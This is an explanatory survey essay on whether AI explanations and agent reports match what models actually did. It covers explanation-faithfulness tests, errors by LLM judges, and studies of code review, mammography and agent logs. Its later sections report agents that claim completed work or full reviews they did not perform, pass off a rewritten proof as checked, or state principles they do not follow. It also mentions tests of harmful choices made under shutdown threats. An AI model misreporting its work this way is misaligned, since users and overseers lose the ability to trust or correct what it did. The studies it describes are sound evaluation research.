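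An explanation can score below zero without leading a reader to infer the opposite verdict. If the model's confidence drops from 95% to 90%, the score is −0.75, but the verdict stays the same. A model trained to be good at labeling is often very confident to begin with, so almost any added text could lower its confidence. Adding an explanation also changes the prompt, and the models had learned to classify reviews without one. Zhao and Daumé compared three wordings of the prompt and found that the resulting rankings of explanations were moderately to strongly similar, but this doesn't test whether zero is the right dividing line. Adding text unrelated to the review would show how much confidence the model loses just because the prompt is longer.

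The researchers also tried to improve the explanations by having each model write 80 per review and training it to prefer the highest-scoring ones over the lowest-scoring ones. Average scores rose for all three models on both sets of reviews. The largest improvement in the abstract, 292.3%, is Yi-1.5's rise from 1.3 to 5.1 on hotel reviews. On product reviews, Mistral rose from −6.5 to −3.7, so its average explanation still counted against its own answer.

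A more consistent explanation could still be made up, so Zhao and Daumé checked whether the new explanations helped other models imitate the first. They trained student models on 10 or 20 examples of the first model's answers and explanations, then tested them on new reviews without explanations. Students trained on the improved explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points higher than students trained on the earlier ones. The training that improved the explanations therefore seems to have added some information about how the first model classifies reviews, as well as making the explanations fit the labels.

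### Changing an input

Faithfulness tests change the case itself. The simplest score for the word-insertion test is the share of inserted words that changed the answer and are mentioned in the explanation, out of all inserted words that changed the answer. A model could score 100% by repeating its whole input, but a reader still wouldn't know which words mattered.

Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often explanations mention words that made no difference. They combine the two rates in the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000 inserted words changed the answer.

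| | Mentioned, of the 100 words that changed the answer | Mentioned, of the 900 that did not | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 40 | 90 | 0.27 |
| Long explanations | 70 | 360 | 0.18 |

The long explanations look much more faithful by the simple score (70% against 40%) but less faithful by the correlation. They just mention both influential and irrelevant words more often. In both rows, the explanations mention influential words 30 percentage points more often than irrelevant ones.

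Siegel and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared models trained to follow instructions with models that imitated explanations written by people. The imitators mentioned fewer words of both kinds, influential and irrelevant, on the two datasets where the human explanations were short, and more of both on the third, where they were long. Even the correlation favored one group on one dataset and the other group on another, and the researchers attribute much of the difference to length. Length can't explain the improvement in larger models, which mentioned more of the influential words and fewer of the irrelevant ones. A shop that asks its model for longer emails may raise the simple score without getting more faithful emails.

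The test also depends on a crude search for the inserted word, which counts "The condition of the box is irrelevant" as a mention of the box but misses synonyms. The test can't detect a reason that would have been sufficient alone if the input already contains another sufficient reason, which is why the shop could not test the opened box on a 41-day-old order.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid inserted words and use pairs of similar cases from real datasets, such as two patients who differ in at most two features. A predictor, which is another model, sees the first case and the answer that the tested model gave. It then predicts the tested model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

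gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 20 percentage points possible. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing, with the predictor's accuracy without the explanation as the baseline.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a gain of 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations by other models that had chosen the same answer helped less, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence that a model can explain its own decisions better than an outsider could, though it applies only to single decisions. Models showed no such advantage on general tendencies.

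In the same experiment, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of taking no active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. Only the record of this second decision showed that the model did not follow its stated principle.

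### Errors by the grader

Code can grade a field by comparing two values. Prose needs a reader, and in most studies the reader is a judge model, so the judge's mistakes affect only one side of the comparison. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate the effect. If the judge accepts a share s of the correct texts and rejects a share r of the wrong ones, and t is the true accuracy, then

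measured accuracy = s × t + (1 − r) × (1 − t)

In their illustration, s is 0.9 and r is 0.7. Suppose the shop's emails are right 90% of the time, as often as its field. The judge's estimate for the emails would be 84%, so the shop would see a 6-point gap that does not exist. If the emails were right only half the time, the estimate would be too high, at 60%.

When s and r are known, the shop can solve the equation for t:

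t = (measured accuracy + r − 1) / (s + r − 1)

If such a judge had produced the 80% in the worked example, the corrected figure would be 83%. People have to grade a sample of the same texts to estimate s and r. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that error rates measured on one system apply to another, and notes that a small remaining bias can reverse the result in a near tie. A researcher who uses a judge for both fields and prose should therefore check it on each.

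A high rate of agreement with people is not enough to show that a judge works. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the human graders 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

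For the judge that accepts everything, the expected agreement is also 70%, so kappa is 0.

Even competent graders can disagree because they apply different standards. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three graders to judge whether open models' reasoning acknowledged a planted hint in 10,276 cases where the models had followed it. A set of search patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases, the same patterns backed by a panel of judge models in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7%. On hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please, the panel and Claude agreed in 56.5% of cases, only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.06). Among the cases with these hints, only the panel found an acknowledgment in 883, and only Claude did in 2.

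Young says the results differed because the patterns look for any mention of the hint, while Claude had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The choice of grader also changed which model ranked first. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve with the panel and seventh with Claude. DeepSeek R1's rate was 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Claude, compared with 39% in Anthropic's 2025 test. That test used different prompts and another version of the model, so the three numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a spread this wide makes it risky to compare percentages from different hint tests.

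### Missing controls and missing answers

To interpret a good score, a researcher needs to know what a useless explanation would score. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* runs a similar control on answers by pairing each question with the options of another question. A model that relies on the question should then score no better than chance. The shop can test its explanations the same way by swapping emails between customers at random. If it refuses 80% of requests, a swapped email will match the recorded decision 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a match rate of 80% for the real emails is only 12 percentage points better than chance.

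Tests that change an input also need to rule out changes in the answer that would have happened anyway. When software picks tokens at random, the same question can get two different answers. Siegel and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable token. Where that isn't possible, a researcher can run the unchanged input several times and see how often the answer varies.

A token limit can cut off a model's response before it states a choice, which leaves nothing to grade. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, tested whether models under pressure, such as a quota or a threat of being shut down, would choose options that do irreversible harm. Their original test required a choice within a few tokens. Two reasoning models used those tokens for reasoning, and about 95% of their responses contained no choice that the software could read. When Northen and Wang let the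 models finish and then extracted the choice through a schema, 96% to 100% of the affected models' responses were usable.

The missing answers had also distorted the results. Two models that had appeared never to choose the harmful option scored 0.173 and 0.136 with the new method, on a scale where 1 means always choosing it. Three newer open models gave a readable choice in only 25% to 45% of cases even with the new method, and Northen and Wang withheld those models' scores.

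When a study compares decision fields with written explanations, a length limit cuts off whichever the model writes last, which is the field if it reasons first and the explanation if it decides first. Counting the missing part as wrong favors whatever came first, while dropping those cases leaves only the ones the model could finish quickly, which may be the easy ones. If 10 of 200 answers are missing, counting them all as wrong puts the score off by at most 5 percentage points, but if 190 are missing, the remaining 10 give almost no information about the model.

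## Labels and scores compared with the reasons written beside them

Researchers have compared labels with the reasons that the same model wrote for them, in tasks where people had already settled the right label, such as code review, mammography and pronunciation grading. The reasons usually support the label. They are less reliable about details, and they often support labels that are wrong. (The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so error rates in current products may differ.)

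### How often the reasons contradict the verdict

Code review suits this comparison because tests can show whether a program works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked five models whether each program met its requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second asked for the verdict and then the reasons, and a third also asked for a corrected program if the verdict was no. GPT-4o then judged whether the reasons supported the verdict, regardless of whether the verdict was right.

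| Model | Contradictions | Verdict "no", but the reasons favor the program | Verdict "yes", but the reasons describe a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 158 | 28% | 72% |

The fifth model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had a more even split of contradictions. Each model reviewed over 1,400 programs under each of the two prompts that asked for reasons, so the counts in the table amount to roughly 2% to 6% of reviews. The share may be higher among reviews that contain reasons, because the third prompt asked for reasons only after a "no". The counts also leave out reasons too vague to support either verdict, and including them raises Gemini's total from 147 to 313.

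If the verdict is "yes" but the text describes a fault, software that reads only the verdict will accept the program, while a developer who reads the text will investigate. This mismatch may occur because the model writes the verdict before it describes the fault. The counts don't show whether the verdict or the text was right.

Asking for reasons also changed the verdicts. On one of the three benchmarks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it had to give only a verdict, and 58.5% when it had to add reasons. It accepted 2.4% of the buggy programs in the first case and none in the second. It wrote the verdict first in both cases, so the request for reasons, not the reasons themselves, must have caused the change. Other models' verdicts changed less or in the opposite direction. A developer who adds a "reason" field to a schema should therefore measure the decisions again,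 even if the new field comes last.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve judge models that wrote their reasons before the verdict. The judges compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, such as truthfulness and naturalness, and chose the first answer, the second or a tie. A text classifier then inferred the verdict from the reasons. The inferred verdict matched the stated one in 86.9% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.9% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.

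The classifier makes errors, so the 29% mismatch rate doesn't mean that Claude contradicted itself in 29% of cases. When given reasons written by people, the same classifier recovered those people's own verdicts only 82.7% of the time. Human readers who inferred verdicts from 390 of the models' explanations agreed with the classifier on just 72%. A low match rate also doesn't necessarily mean poor reasons, since Claude's reasons covered more of the points in the human reasons than any other model's did.

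### Right about the whole, wrong about the parts

A model can reach the right verdict and still misidentify the fault. Jin and Chen used a judge to compare the models' reasons with the known bug in programs the models had correctly rejected. The reasons matched the symptom, such as a wrong output, in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The symptom is much easier to guess because most buggy programs in such a collection produce wrong output.

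One of their examples suggests that both figures are rough. A function that should count the digits of a number stops when the remaining number is 12 instead of 0. The model identified the faulty condition and gave the right repair, but it called the problem missing logic, while the benchmark lists it as a wrong value, so the judge recorded a mismatch. A developer could still have fixed the bug from this explanation. The judge accepted the model's description of the symptom, which wrongly says that the loop also stops too early for 11223305. If the loop removes one digit at a time, that number never becomes 12, and the program runs forever.

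Speech grading allows a closer comparison, because the labels and the reasons cover the same items. In *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to grade Mandarin speakers reading English sentences aloud. In a single response, the model rates the sentence for accuracy, fluency and prosody (rhythm and intonation), then every word and every speech sound, and finally writes its reasons. For 2,500 test recordings, the researchers had another model extract the claims about each item from the reasons, then correlated these claims with the first model's labels and with labels from human graders.

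| Item | Cases where the reasons mention it | Reasons and the model's own labels | Reasons and human labels | Model's labels and human labels, all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence accuracy | 1,826 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Sentence fluency | 1,940 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Sentence prosody | 1,905 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Single words | 256 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Single sounds | 173 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

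In every row, the model's labels follow the human labels more closely than its reasons do. The difference is small for whole sentences and large for single sounds, where the reasons are almost useless. For example, the comment "The word TROOPS has a slight error in the second letter" refers to spelling, although the task is about sound. Part of the training may explain the difference, since it taught the model to prefer correct sets of labels to altered ones but did not compare reasons in this way.

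This is the best support in these studies for the claim that the record is more reliable than the explanation, though the last two columns don't cover the same cases. The model tended to name particular words and sounds when the speech was poor, so the grades in those cases probably cover a narrower range, which usually lowers correlations. Errors in the extraction would also lower the figures for the reasons, and Parikh and colleagues call the results for words and sounds approximate.

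The model's explanations also tended to be lenient when its labels were. They were negative in tone for 88.1% of the sentences the model gave a low label, but for only 44.5% of those human graders gave a low label. A learner who got an undeserved good grade would therefore usually get a kind explanation too.

### Labels and reasons that are wrong together

In the *PRIMEAPE* study, a verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the human annotator's. The classifier inferred the model's verdict from 65.8% of the explanations for wrong verdicts. Human readers, who saw neither the question nor the two answers, inferred the model's verdict from 87% and the correct verdict from only 2%. Some of these verdicts may reflect reasonable differences of taste, because a single person labeled each pair before a reviewer checked it. Even so, readers will almost never catch a bad verdict by looking for reasons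 that support the opposite one.

The same pattern appears in code review, where differences in taste can't explain it. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half, the model claimed there was a logic error, and in 14% it cited a requirement that was not in the specification. These reasons were consistent with the rejections even though both were wrong.

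*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme case. The researchers gave 5,106 mammograms to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model chose a category on BI-RADS, the radiologists' standard scale from 0 to 6, where 0 means more images are needed and 1 means nothing looks abnormal. It also rated its confidence in every option and wrote one sentence of reasoning, and a rule-based program then extracted a category from that sentence. The label and the sentence were both wrong in 56% of the readable cases for MedGemma, 83% for Lingshu, 89% for InternVL3 and 92% for Qwen2-VL. Always choosing the most common category would have been right 59.4% of the time, more often than any of the models.

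The labels were not consistently more accurate than the sentences here. MedGemma's labels were 6.7 percentage points more accurate than its sentences, but the other three models' labels were 3.4 to 4.3 points less accurate than their sentences. On a second task, rating breast density, each model's labels and sentences differed in accuracy by at most half a point.

One exam from the study shows that a correct label can be misleading. InternVL3 chose category 0, which the benchmark counted as correct, but its sentence described the breast as normal with no abnormalities, which is category 1. MedGemma also described the exam as normal and chose category 1, which fits that description, but got no credit. Neither description explains why a radiologist would want more images. InternVL3's label also contradicts its description, but the rule-based program recorded that the two agreed, presumably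 because the sentence also named category 0. The program had matched a human reader on 81% of 120 test sentences, but it looks first for a category number, so it can miss contradictions of this kind.

The record was right and the explanation wrong in this case, but that is little evidence that the record is reliable. InternVL3 was right on about 8% of these mammograms, less often than someone picking categories at random. When Nam and colleagues shuffled the answer options and added a few fillers, 57% of its answers changed. MedGemma still chose a BI-RADS category every time they replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photo or a blank image, or left it out, although "none of the above" was an option. A model can produce a label and a matching sentence without using the image.

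Agreement is good evidence only when the two sources can fail separately. Suppose two radiologists work independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time. The chance that they are right when they agree is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

If the second radiologist instead writes a justification for whatever the first one decided, they always agree, and the chance that they are right stays at 80%. A model that writes its reasons after the label is much closer to this arrangement. Writing the reasons first doesn't make the reasons and the label independent either, because a mistake in the reasons can carry over into the label.

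The order of the verdict and the reasons affects how well they match. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judge models decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met given criteria. Reasons written after the verdict were more consistent with it than reasons written before, and true-or-false verdicts matched their reasons better than ratings from 0 to 10 did. Each finding held in seven of eight settings. Putting the verdict first didn't generally make it less accurate, and in five settings it gave the highest accuracy of the three formats tested. A developer can therefore raise consistency just by reordering the fields, which is another reason not to treat consistency as a measure of truth.

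### Can the reasons help to find wrong labels?

Reasons for wrong labels may still differ in wording from reasons for right ones. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, tested this on transcripts of mathematics lessons. Four models labeled teachers' remarks with one of six "talk moves", such as restating a student's answer or pressing for reasoning, and added a short reason. This produced 30,300 labels with reasons, many for the same remarks. They then trained a conventional classifier to predict, from the words of the reason alone, whether the label matched the experts' label. On transcripts it had not seen, it was right 81.1% of the time.

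If recall refers to correct labels, as the researchers' discussion suggests, the published precision and recall imply that about 54% of the labels were correct. The classifier did much better than guessing, catching about 76% of the wrong labels and mistakenly flagging 15% of the correct ones.

It is less clear what the classifier had learned. The label can usually be inferred from the reason, since "repeats the student's answer verbatim" almost certainly belongs to restating. If the models were better at some labels than others, the classifier could score well by learning which labels were often wrong, without telling good reasons from bad ones. Ahtisham and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each label, which removes this shortcut. The F1 scores were 0.86 for pressing for accuracy and 0.78 for restating, but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning and 0.46 for getting students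 to relate to one another's ideas. Even 0.86 is hard to interpret, because a classifier that always predicts "correct" would get that score if three quarters of the labels were correct.

The researchers report that reasons for wrong labels were usually longer and contained more hedges such as "might", but these averages are of little use to someone reading a single reason. In their example of a hedge, the model wrote that a teacher was clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". A count of hedging words would include this "might", even though the doubt is about the floating object and not the label.

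*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) reports no reliable gain from using a model's explanations to help check its labels. The labels described a news article's attitude toward a named person or organization. A small classifier made the first decision, and Gemma 3 27B, an open language model, reconsidered the cases in which the classifier was least confident. Gemma returned an explanation and several structured fields with each label, and the researchers used these as additional inputs for checking the label. They describe this as an exploratory pilot and don't conclude that explanations can never help.

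The two results are compatible because the studies had different goals. The classroom study predicted errors, while the sentiment study tried to improve the final labels, which also requires finding the right label. On one Slovenian collection, 90 of the classifier's 216 least confident labels were wrong. In its better version, Gemma corrected 11 of them and changed 9 correct labels to wrong ones. Low confidence was already a useful warning without any explanation, since the error rate was 42% in this least confident tenth, compared with 20% overall. Ahtisham and colleagues used the text alone, so their result doesn't show whether reasons would add anything to such a confidence score.

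In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 sort film reviews, news items and encyclopedia entries into categories and explain each choice, then checked which words from the input the explanations repeated. A simple word-based classifier identified up to five words in each text that counted most strongly for a category and five that counted most strongly against it. For news items, explanations of correct labels mentioned 15% of the contradicting words, compared with 25% for wrong labels. The other two collections showed the same pattern.

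The contradicting words may support DeepSeek-R1's answer rather than count against it. By Patil's detailed description, a word is contradicting if it counts against the category that the word-based classifier chose. When that classifier is right and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, a word against the right category may well favor DeepSeek-R1's answer. The explanation would then be citing words that make the wrong label look right, which fits the *PRIMEAPE* finding that most reasons support the verdict even when it is wrong.

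Any such warning sign becomes less useful as the labels get more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 labeled 96.5% of the film reviews correctly. A detector with the classroom classifier's error rates would flag 76% of the wrong labels and 15% of the correct ones, so about five flags in six would be false alarms.

Checking for contradictions between the label and the reasons is simpler, and any contradiction is worth reviewing because at least one of the two must be wrong. But this check won't find most errors. With the prompt that asked for a fix, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 451 correct programs from a single benchmark, while it produced only 61 contradictions across all three benchmarks and both prompts.

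Jin and Chen got much better results by testing the model's corrections instead of reading its reasons. When a model rejected a program and supplied a corrected version, they ran both. If the original passed the tests and the corrected version behaved the same way or failed, they changed the verdict to "yes". Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on one benchmark and from 69.0% to 28.9% on another, though most models accepted slightly more buggy programs. But the method relies on the benchmarks' own tests, and a reviewer who already has good tests needs the model's verdict much less.

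## What agents say they did compared with their logs

In the studies of labels and reasons, the same model wrote both the label and the reason. With an agent, the model writes the final report, but code logs the tool calls, whether or not the report mentions them, so researchers can check the report against a record the model didn't write.

### Checking a report claim by claim

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. A language model split each agent's final report into separate claims. About 63% of the claims were about something the agent had done, 32% were about an outcome, such as a fixed bug, and 5% were about something the agent had left alone. Software then checked each claim against the session's log. If a claim named a file or a command,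 it searched the log for that name. For a claim like "I did not modify the config", it checked that no entry touched the file. These rules couldn't settle about half of the claims, so a language model judged those.

In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass." The log shows that it read files and ran commands, but the commands only searched the text of the test files and never ran the tests. The tests may well pass, but the log contains no evidence that they do. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, though its log contains no push. To support a claim about an outcome, a log needs an entry for the step that checked the outcome, as well as entries for the work. For test results, a product can avoid relying on the agent's claim by showing the user the test program's own output.

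These examples don't show how common such claims are. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36% of them, while the model had labeled 67% as supported. Agreement was poor (kappa = 0.19), so they draw no conclusion from the model's count of unsupported claims. They chose the 99 claims to cover each type of verdict the model had given, so the 36% is not an estimate for all reports.

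They could measure how much of the log a report leaves out, which they call omission:

omission = 1 − (log entries that a claim refers to) / (all log entries)

A report that mentions 3 of 60 actions has an omission score of 0.95. The average score over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average.

Omission scores are high mostly because reports are short. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The method links each claim to at most one action, so such a report can't score below 1 − 4/59 ≈ 0.93, however accurate it is. For example, "I updated the twelve test files" would count as a reference to one edit. The score is also a weak predictor of whether the developer will later change or remove the agent's code, since omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

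Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports describe the agent's original plan instead of its actions. They measured how much of the report's sequence of actions appeared, in order, in the plan, and subtracted how much appeared, in order, in the log. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the higher this difference was (rank correlation 0.55). Part of the correlation comes from the measure itself, because if the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and the difference can't be above zero. The measure doesn't force the difference above zero when agents depart from their plans, but where they had departed furthest, the reports tended to match the plan more than the log.

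### Claims of work that never happened

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a completion report as unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the execution trace does not support that conclusion. The trace is the full sequence of the agent's steps and their results. Under this definition, a report can be brief without being unfaithful.

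Suppose a user asks for a summary of a file that the agent can't open. If the agent reports the problem, its report is faithful. If it summarizes similar material from the internet and presents that as a summary of the file, the report is unfaithful. Mentioning the substitution would have made it faithful. "Unfaithful" here means that the report is incorrect about the work, whether or not it names what produced a decision.

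Xu and colleagues labeled 940 of 3,210 agent runs (29%) as unfaithful, but this is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. To build training data for a detector that reads the model's internal activations, they gave agents tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, added tasks that worked normally, and resampled to get a more even mix. When the detector signaled a risk, the agent had to review its own history, which reduced unfaithful reports by an average of 40.6%.

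*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five tasks that were long but possible. Each task asked the model to review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of 240 mathematical proofs, and to report how it had scoped the review. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involved code. A program then used the logs to identify which files the agent had touched. A file counted as touched if a single line unique to it had appeared in a tool's output, so an agent could touch a long file while reading almost none of it.

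Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 68% of the 1,140 runs. A judge model received the list of untouched files and sorted the reports on these incomplete reviews into three groups.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Report claims a full review | Report doesn't mention the gap | Report admits the gap | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
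| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
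| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it claims a full review or leaves the gap unmentioned. By that definition, 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The two kinds are not equally bad, and models differ in which they produce. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually left the gap out, while Claude Opus 5 either made a false claim or admitted the gap. (A form with a separate entry for each file would at least rule out silence.)

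The false claims mattered because they hid incomplete reviews from users. The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that touched every file failed to report 32% of the defects, compared with 58% for agents that falsely claimed a full review. Agents that admitted a gap failed to report 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

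In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, additional agents that take over parts of the work. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. The total number of misleading reports, which matters more to a user who can't tell which reviews are incomplete, fell from 276 to 183.

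The high rates also depend on the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. The 80% therefore applies to incomplete reports on long, tedious reviews. An agent has much less to leave undone when it only has to change one line in one file.

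### Which way the errors go

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents. For 61 runs that ended with a final report, they compared the report with the coding agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received. They counted a report as contradicted only if these records conflicted with it, not merely because the delivered software later failed a hidden test.

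| Final report | Number | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claims completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admits partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

All nine contradicted reports claimed completion. If the contradictions had fallen on reports at random, the chance of this would have been

C(40, 9) / C(61, 9) ≈ 0.016

so luck is an unlikely explanation, though the calculation treats the reports as independent when many came from the same model or task. With only 21 admissions, the true rate of contradictions among them could still be as high as 13%.

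In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another, a judge scored Qwen3.6's work 5 out of 100 on both examples, and one round later Qwen3.6 called the work complete and validated. DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead understated its results, writing that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

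A developer with little time should therefore check claims of success before admissions of failure. The pattern also fits the idea that models learn to do what they are graded on in training. A grader that reads only the final report may reward a confident claim of completion more than an honest account of what's missing. OpenAI has blamed such graders for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models came after this change, and that 94% of those models' reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Their experiment didn't test whether training was the cause.

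### What a log can miss

A missing log entry counts against a claim only if the log would have recorded the event. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, an agent reported "Created PR #117", and they found no command in the log that would have created it. But a log of one session leaves out what happened in earlier sessions, what the developer did by hand, and what an automatic test service did on another computer, so a claim the log doesn't support may still be true.

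Subagents create the same problem. The coding tools in the overclaiming study store subagents' actions in separate records, so Smyth and colleagues had to merge these into the main log before counting files. Otherwise, a file that only a subagent had read would have appeared unread, and some accurate reports would have looked false.

A log can also contain a misleading entry. One of the agents built in the AgentSWE experiment reported that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, but nobody had applied the change, and a file was still missing from the workspace. Wang and colleagues note that a "completed" entry in the product's log doesn't show that the workspace reached the intended state. A log written by code is good evidence that the code reached a certain line, but someone has to check the workspace to find out whether the file exists.

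Ordinary logs can't verify some of the claims agents make about their work. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in corrected form without noting the change, and wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. The log shows that the model received the file, but not whether it checked the proof or replaced it with a familiar one.

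### Descriptions of code changes

A reviewer can also compare a coding agent's account of its work with the code it changed. Coding agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase with a description for reviewers. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and flagged a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of them, or 1.7%.

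They flagged requests by a formula:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope term compares the length of the description with the size of the change. The file-type term is low if, for example, the description mentions tests but the change contains no test files. The task-type term compares the wording with the kind of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch. On 600 requests that the researchers had labeled by hand, 74% of the flagged ones were real mismatches, and the formula caught 55% of all the real ones. If those rates held everywhere, the true number would be about

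406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550

or 2.4% of the requests. They may not hold, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores. The formula is also blind to a description that has the right length and mentions the right files but is wrong about what the code does.

Gong and colleagues classified 432 partial and serious mismatches by hand. In 45%, the description claimed changes that the code didn't contain. In another 22%, it left out significant changes, and in 19% it consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text.

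Developers accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this difference comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged requests and had only 3.4% of those accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%, based on the study's figures for each agent. Reviewers may also have rejected some requests because they lacked code. A mismatch was still associated with lower acceptance after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change, but this doesn't show that the description caused the rejection. They advise reviewers to make sure the change isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

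*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) reached a more favorable result from the same collection of pull requests. It measured how similar descriptions were to the changed code in 24,014 requests by agents and 5,081 by people. Agents' descriptions were at least as close to the code as people's on all four measures. On one measure that compares meaning and not just shared words, agents averaged 0.83 and people 0.78.

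The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Even after correcting for missed cases, the first found no serious mismatch in about 98% of requests. The second included only requests that developers had accepted, which excludes most of the flagged ones. It also measured how similar a description was to the code change, not whether it was true, so "fixes the date parser" and "breaks the date parser" would score about the same for a change to the date parser. Still, this is the best evidence here on ordinary work, and it suggests that most descriptions of code changes at least concern the right change. The much higher rates in the file reviews come from tasks with a lot of work that agents could skip.

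### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

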